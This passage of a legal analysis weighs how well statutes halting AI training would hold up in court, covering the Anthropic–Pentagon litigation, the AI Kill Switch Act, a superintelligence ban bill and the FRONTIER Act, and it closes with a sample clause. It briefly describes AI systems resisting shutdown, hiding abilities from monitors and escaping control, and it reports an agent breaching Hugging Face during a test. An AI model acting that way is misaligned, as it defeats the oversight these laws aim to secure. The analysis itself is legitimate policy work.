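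The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation 2–1 on September 25. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that the 2018 law covers anyone who may manipulate a product to deny some of its functions. In their view, the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic said it had no way to switch off a deployed model. The majority answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

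The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. The judges accepted that the Pentagon needed to act quickly and could hear from Anthropic afterward. They held that any failure to give the notice required by statute was harmless, because Anthropic later responded and Hegseth kept his decision.

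Judge Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" to require deception or subversion, not open enforcement of a contract, because the law lists it alongside words like "sabotage". She warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Her reading fits the surrounding words better, but the phrase "any person" supports the majority's reading, since the older law says "adversary" instead.

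The two rulings can both stand because they involve different statutes. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported the government's argument that the designations were separate agency actions, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the older law. The courts' views of the government's motive are harder to reconcile, since both designations arose from the same dispute in the same week.

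On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and conflicts with earlier decisions (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). In late November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would likely agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the petition is publicly known as of December 5, so the second designation remains in force. After the California ruling, the government was expected to appeal (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

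### When a halt targets one critic

If Commerce halted one developer's training run a week after the company's chief executive criticized the President, the developer would add a retaliation claim to its suit. That claim would survive even if Commerce relied on ECRA, but the timing alone probably wouldn't be enough to win. The developer's chances would improve greatly if officials had publicly insulted the company, or if a rival with similar test results had received no order.

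Commerce's best defense would be evidence that it would have stopped any developer in the same position. That evidence could include test results from before the criticism, a written standard that it also applied to rivals, and a decision by staff who had no part in the political dispute. The D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term gave the Pentagon a reason to act that was unrelated to speech. A failed safety test could give Commerce such a reason for a halt.

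A court might defer to the government less than the D.C. Circuit did, because in that case the military was choosing what to buy, and courts give officials more freedom as customers than as regulators. Judge Lin refused to apply the more lenient free-speech test for government contractors because the measures against Anthropic went far beyond ending a contract. A training halt regulates what a company does with its own computers, so the government would have an even weaker claim to that test.

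Courts might still defer considerably to a halt order if the evidence were strong, because the danger could be much greater than losing a software supplier. The D.C. Circuit was willing to accept the Pentagon's prediction about what Anthropic might do with a future version of Claude. A judge could likewise accept a prediction about an unfinished model if the statute covered the danger and officials could explain why they had stopped this developer and not its competitors.

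## Which drafting choices make a halt statute easier to defend?

Careful drafting can remove many legal objections to a halt. The easiest design to defend is probably a short halt that Congress itself imposes on training above a stated amount of computation. An official's only powers would be to grant exemptions and to extend the halt once. None of the main bills from 2026 takes that form. Senator Sanders's two bills would have Congress directly stop advanced AI development or data center construction, while two bipartisan House bills would let a Cabinet secretary issue emergency orders.

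### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced H.R. 9917 on July 23, 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported in late November that the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee and that Lieu wanted it passed before this Congress ends.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security give them orders in an emergency. The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The company must also offer the system to third parties, and the company and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

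The Secretary can issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. These incidents include:

- interference by a system with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- concealment by a system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
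- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company also has 60 days from receiving the order to ask the D.C. Circuit to review it. After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the Secretary can fine a company up to $20 million for each day that it defies an emergency order.

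The bill never mentions training. An order must require "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", which "may include" stopping inference, cutting off users or shutting the system down. The government could argue that "may include" leaves room for other measures, and that the bill elsewhere suggests limiting a system's "compute allocation" as a graduated response. If a model already on sale hid its abilities from its monitors, an order to stop fine-tuning it would have a fair chance in court, because more training might make the problem worse.

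An order to stop a new pre-training run would probably fail. The listed actions all concern a system already running, and the bill describes its graduated measures as a "deployment-corrections framework". A model still in training has no customers or revenue, so it probably isn't a covered system. The bill defines the technology as a "system developed" with a certain amount of computing power, which describes a single model better than a product line. The Secretary might argue that "technology" means a whole line, such as Claude, including its next version. Since *Loper Bright*, a court would settle that dispute without deferring to the Secretary, and the major questions doctrine would count against the broader reading.

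The bill might not cover incidents like the one OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, in which an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast, the breach began during an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

The Secretary could try to close these gaps by using a power to update the definitions of "covered entity" and "covered technology" every year. A rule that dropped the customer and revenue tests would cover models used only inside a company. But updating a definition usually means adjusting it, not removing most of its conditions. A wider definition also wouldn't add training to the list of things the Secretary can stop.

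### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled on September 23 contains a permanent ban and a temporary pause, and the pause would be much easier to defend. Cappelletti (2026) wrote in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress.

According to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026), the ban in the bill's text covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks and systems that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' earlier summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also covered systems that only match human performance.

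Even the narrower definition would be hard to apply before training. A developer would have to decide which humans to compare the model with and how many tasks make up "most", then predict what the finished model will be able to do. A wrong guess could be a crime, with a sentence of up to 20 years in some cases. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. Sanders and Casar compare the prison sentence to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but someone who builds a nuclear weapon knows that they are building one. A developer could argue that the definition is too vague to support a prison sentence, and would have a good chance of winning.

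The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design weapons, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A court would be more likely to treat the ban as a restriction on speech where it covers deception than where it covers self-modification, which concerns what a program does to itself. To decide whether a model can deceive people, an official would have to judge the content of its output.

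The pause would start at once and apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. A developer can calculate whether a run crosses that line, and no official has to decide anything before the pause begins, so challengers could not object that Congress had left that decision to an agency. The way the pause ends is harder to defend. Stan reports that it would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. A President could keep the pause going for years by never filling the department's senior posts, which would strengthen claims under the First Amendment and the Takings Clause. A President who disliked the pause could instead declare the department fully staffed after a month.

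Once the pause ended, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call reports that they would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. Developers could challenge these approval requirements as prior restraints.

### A halt on construction

Sanders's earlier bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214; U.S. Senate, 2026), would stop construction instead of training. Nobody could build or upgrade an AI data center until Congress passed laws on AI safety, jobs, electricity bills and several other subjects and expressly ended the moratorium. No official would make a finding or grant an exemption, so challengers would have no nondelegation, major questions or APA claim against the moratorium itself. A free-speech claim would also be weak, because building a data center is even further from speech than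 running a computation.

The bill covers any site used for AI models "at scale" but doesn't define that phrase. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or that use liquid cooling, even if nobody uses them for AI. Builders would have to stop projects already under way, and the lack of an end date would help their takings claims. The findings quote business leaders' warnings about AI, in several cases alongside their net worth, but contain no evidence that stopping construction would prevent the harms described.

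The moratorium also wouldn't stop training, because developers could keep using their existing data centers, although they couldn't upgrade them. The bill sets no fines, so the Justice Department would probably have to ask a court to order each builder to stop.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) comes closest to a workable delegated halt. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on the same day that the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced (LegiScan, 2026). On November 19 Trahan outlined changes to how the bill would affect state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported that no new bill text had followed.

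The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control.

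The Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a new written finding based on current facts. Each order would have to state the criteria for ending it.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer respond to such a risk with a letter under export law. That would protect developers from improvised orders, but if a court struck the new procedure down, the government would want its powers under the older statutes back.

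### Who decides to stop training, and on what evidence?

The simplest way to improve any of these bills would be to mention training explicitly. The FRONTIER Act uses "development", which ordinarily includes training, so it would probably clearly authorize an order stopping a training run. But the bill elsewhere lists "development, training, evaluation, or release" as separate items, and a developer would argue that Congress would have mentioned training here too if it had meant to include it. The bill also defines a foundation model as one "made available or used" in commerce, which might exclude a half-trained model that nobody has used yet. A few extra words would avoid both arguments, though a court would probably reject them anyway, partly because a company becomes a frontier developer under the bill once it has "initiated the training" of such a model.

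Explicit wording makes a bill harder to pass, since some members of Congress who would vote for "appropriate measures" won't vote for "stop training". It also makes it easier for developers to see what the law doesn't cover. For example, a company that can't train a larger model might improve an existing one by running it longer on each question, which takes more inference but no training.

A halt is even easier to defend if Congress imposes it and the agency can only lift or extend it. Letting the agency lift the halt raises few delegation problems, because Congress has already chosen the ban. Extending it is closer to ordering a new halt, so the statute should require a finding for an extension even if it lets the Secretary end the halt freely. But Congress would have to act before it knows which training run will be dangerous. A general ban also stops careful developers along with reckless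 ones, whereas an order under the FRONTIER Act can apply to one model.

When a statute delegates the power to halt AI training, the trigger matters as much as the power itself. The AI Kill Switch Act requires an incident that has already happened, which is easier to prove than a forecast but comes too late if the goal is to prevent a dangerous model from existing. The Act also covers some minor incidents. If an AI agent ignored an instruction in some "high-stakes context", the Secretary could call that a loss-of-control scenario, even if the agent did no damage.

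The FRONTIER Act's trigger works better for training because it covers impending risks and sets a high minimum for the harm. It also excludes risks from information already available in a similar form from ordinary sources, which would help the government answer the free-speech objection that a model only provides information people could find in a library. The exclusion doesn't extend to information available only from rival AI models, so it wouldn't apply on the basis of Anthropic's June 2026 argument that other models could do the same thing. Any specific trigger, however, may fail to cover a new kind of danger.

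Congress should also make its own findings when it imposes a halt. Hearings where experts present test results and opponents suggest narrower rules would support those findings better than lists of alarming quotations. However, hearings take time, and a developer who challenges the halt can quote the opponents' testimony.

### How three kinds of threshold age

A compute threshold protects best against vagueness and free-speech claims, but a fixed number goes out of date. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

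The FRONTIER Act's threshold is exactly 10²⁶. Those Claude models would not count as frontier models, so the Secretary couldn't suspend work on them however dangerous they were. Commerce couldn't fix this by rule, because the Act lets it raise the threshold but not lower it.

A threshold set in dollars goes out of date faster than one set in operations. Suppose a chip can perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, runs at 40% of that speed in training, and rents for $2 an hour. It then performs about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Suppose also that the price of computation halves every two years, and that better methods cut the computation needed for a dangerous ability to a third each year. The table shows the results if reaching that ability takes 10²⁷ operations in 2026. All the figures are invented.

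| Year | Operations needed | Cost of the run | Above a 10²⁶ line? | Above a $100 million line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10²⁷ | $690 million | Yes | Yes |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | $39 million | Yes, barely | No |
| 2030 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $2 million | No | No |

The dollar threshold stops working sooner because the run needs fewer operations and each operation costs less. A chip shortage could also make the threshold stricter. If rental prices doubled in 2026, $100 million would buy only about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, and the law would cover runs that had been below the threshold.

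If a statute uses the price of computation to decide which AI systems it covers, the date of that price matters. The AI Kill Switch Act refers to the "prevailing market price" but doesn't specify a date. A system trained with $120 million of computation in 2026 might therefore be valued at $60 million in 2028 and lose coverage while people were still using it. California's SB 1047, a 2024 AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, avoided this problem by using average prices at the start of training. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a legal analysis written after the veto, explains that the bill's final version covered only models that exceeded both a compute threshold and a $100 million cost threshold. This would have protected smaller companies as computation became cheaper, but a dangerous model could have avoided coverage if it was efficient enough to fall below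 either threshold.

A line based on capability would catch the dangerous model in all three years, if anyone could measure the ability in time. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that developers generally can't measure a model's capabilities until they have trained it. Officials can therefore use a capability line to decide when to restrict a finished model, but it is a poor guide to which training runs a developer may start. It also gives developers a reason not to test for the banned ability.

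Congress could instead choose a lower compute threshold. The 10²⁵ threshold in the Sanders–Casar pause would still cover the run in 2030. But a run of that size costs only about $7 million at the 2026 price, so the pause would stop many more companies. The government would have to explain why their models were dangerous enough to justify the burden.

### Giving an agency power over the line

An agency that can change the definition can respond to better algorithms, and since *Loper Bright* Congress should grant that power expressly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* gives the example of a statute on the energy efficiency of "small electric motors". The Energy Department decided in 2010 that a motor of up to 3 horsepower could be small, while manufacturers wanted the limit at 1 horsepower. A court deferred to the department in 2011. Today a court would have to interpret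 "small" itself, unless it found that Congress had left the question to the department.

An agency may need the power to add new tests as well as change the numerical threshold. Export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform per second. The government kept raising the limit as ordinary computers passed it, and eventually the measure itself stopped being useful. A statute that lets an agency adjust the 10²⁶-operation threshold wouldn't necessarily let it add another test if developers found ways to improve models without using many training operations.

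The AI Kill Switch Act lists factors for the Secretary to consider when updating the definitions, but it also lets the Secretary consider any others that "the Secretary determines relevant". That would invite a challenge under a stricter nondelegation test. A minimum threshold that the agency couldn't go below would reduce that risk.

Updating a threshold through ordinary rulemaking can take from several months to several years, although Congress can set deadlines or shorten the comment period. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new threshold couldn't take effect until 180 days after publication, and a six-month halt would be over by then. For a halt that short, it makes more sense for Congress to set a low threshold at the start and let the agency exempt runs that turn out to be safe.

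### Review, fines and an end date

The AI Kill Switch Act's five-day deadline for an answer matches the one the Supreme Court approved for coal mine closures in *Hodel*. But the mine orders expired after 30 days unless officials held a hearing, whereas an order under the Act has no end date. The Act also treats silence as a refusal, which could hurt the government. If the Secretary never answered the company's evidence, government lawyers would have no explanation to defend in the D.C. Circuit.

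The FRONTIER Act would give a developer a hearing and a decision within 30 days of its request, along with all the information the Secretary relied on. But no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one. A developer could lose 45 days of training without a judge considering whether the evidence supported the order. The bill preserves claims that the emergency power itself is unconstitutional but doesn't mention claims that a particular order was retaliation for speech. A court would probably hear those claims anyway, because it would require a much clearer statement before concluding that Congress had barred them.

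Anyone who willfully violated an order would face up to 10 years in prison. The bill appears to prevent a defendant from arguing at trial that a provisional order was unlawful, the defense Justice Marshall considered essential in *Touby*. Congress could avoid this problem by letting an order take effect immediately and requiring a court to rule within a few weeks. But a judge would then have to decide a technical question quickly and might suspend a halt that the public needed.

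The two House bills differ in who imposes fines. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would impose them directly, so a company that defied an order for 60 days could be fined $1.2 billion without a jury trial. The government would argue that the duty is new and has no common-law equivalent, but relying on that argument would be risky after *Jarkesy*. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General would have to sue for penalties of up to $10 million a day. Going to court is slower, but the bill compensates by requiring the judge to order compliance once the government shows that someone has violated an order or is about to.

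An end date makes a halt easier to defend against takings and free-speech claims, because developers can still use their chips and train their models after the halt. The Supreme Court's warning about moratoria longer than a year suggests a total limit of 12 months. But developers who know the end date can wait and start their largest training runs the day the halt ends. Congress may also fail to renew a halt that is still needed, as it could with most of the Defense Production Act, which is due to expire on December 11.

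Neither House bill contains a severability clause, which provides that the rest of a law stays in force if a court strikes down part of it. Courts usually try to preserve the rest even without such a clause. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), political groups challenged a ban on robocalls to cell phones because it exempted calls to collect government debts. They won, but the Supreme Court removed the exemption and left the ban in place. A halt statute should therefore specify what happens if a court strikes down its exemptions, because a successful challenge could otherwise make the halt stricter than Congress intended.

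### A sample clause

The following text combines most of these choices.

> (a) For six months after this Act takes effect, no person may train an artificial intelligence model in the United States using more than 10²⁵ operations.
>
> (b) To "train" a model means to set or change its weights by computation. The count includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data for the model, but excludes computation used to train a model released before this Act took effect. The Secretary of Commerce may define by rule how to count operations.
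>
> (c) The Secretary shall exempt a run within 14 days if the developer shows that it meets the security and shutdown standards in section 4.
>
> (d) The Secretary may extend the halt once, for up to six months, after publishing a written finding that runs above the limit are likely to produce a model that can attack critical infrastructure without human help.
>
> (e) A developer may challenge an extension or the denial of an exemption in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, which shall rule within 30 days. Nothing in this Act limits a constitutional claim.
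>
> (f) The Attorney General may sue for an injunction and for a civil penalty of up to $20 million for each day of violation.
>
> (g) If a court holds any provision invalid, the rest remains in force, except that the halt ends if the court invalidates subsection (c).

Subsection (a) expressly covers training and makes the halt Congress's own decision. It also stops runs already under way, which makes a takings claim more likely but prevents a rush to start before the law takes effect. Its threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover some frontier models that a 10²⁶ threshold would miss.

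The counting rule in (b) prevents a dispute over synthetic data. Excluding earlier computation on released models lets developers fix faults in products that people already use, but doesn't let them finish a large run in progress. The Secretary's power covers only the method of counting, so a court is unlikely to see it as a power to decide whom to regulate.

The exemption in (c) gives the government a good answer to the objection that the halt stops harmless runs along with dangerous ones. The exemption depends on security and shutdown standards rather than the model's subject. Even an exemption for models that only forecast the weather would make the law depend on subject. The word "shall" gives a developer that meets the standards a right to proceed, so section 4 would need precise tests. Congress could delete (c) to stop every large run, but the halt would then be harder to defend under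 the First Amendment.

The danger named in (d) is an action by a model rather than an explanation it gives a reader. Allowing only one extension limits the halt to 12 months in total. Because the finding is about large training runs in general, the Secretary would need evidence from more than one developer's model, and a court could set aside an extension that lacked it.

The clause includes no prison terms. A developer that ignored an injunction would be in contempt of court, which would give the government a faster way to stop the training run than a criminal trial. The government would still have to seek the penalty in court, where the developer could demand a jury.

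A developer could still sue over the clause. It could argue that large runs aren't dangerous enough to justify the halt, and the government couldn't rebut that with the wording alone. It would need evidence in Congress's record. The developer could also ask for compensation, although the halt's short duration would make that claim hard to win.

### The choices compared

| Drafting choice | Challenge it reduces | Cost |
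|---|---|---|
| Name training expressly | No statutory authority; major questions | Harder to pass; developers can improve models in other ways |
| Congress imposes the halt, and an agency only lifts or extends it | Nondelegation; major questions | Congress must act early, and careful developers have to stop too |
| State the findings and triggers | Nondelegation; arbitrary decision; free speech | New dangers may not fit, and developers can attack the evidence |
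| Give express power to update definitions | Agency misread the statute (*Loper Bright*) | Nondelegation risk if the power has no limits |
| Regulate computation, not content | Free speech; vagueness | Misses efficient dangerous models and stops some harmless large ones |
| Provide prompt review after the order | Due process | A judge may suspend a needed halt after a rushed hearing |
| Seek fines in court | Right to a jury | Slower, unless the government can also get a quick injunction |
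| Set an end date | Takings; free speech | Developers can wait it out, and Congress may fail to renew it |
| Add a severability clause with a fallback | Loss of the whole statute over one invalid part | What remains may be a law that Congress wouldn't have passed |
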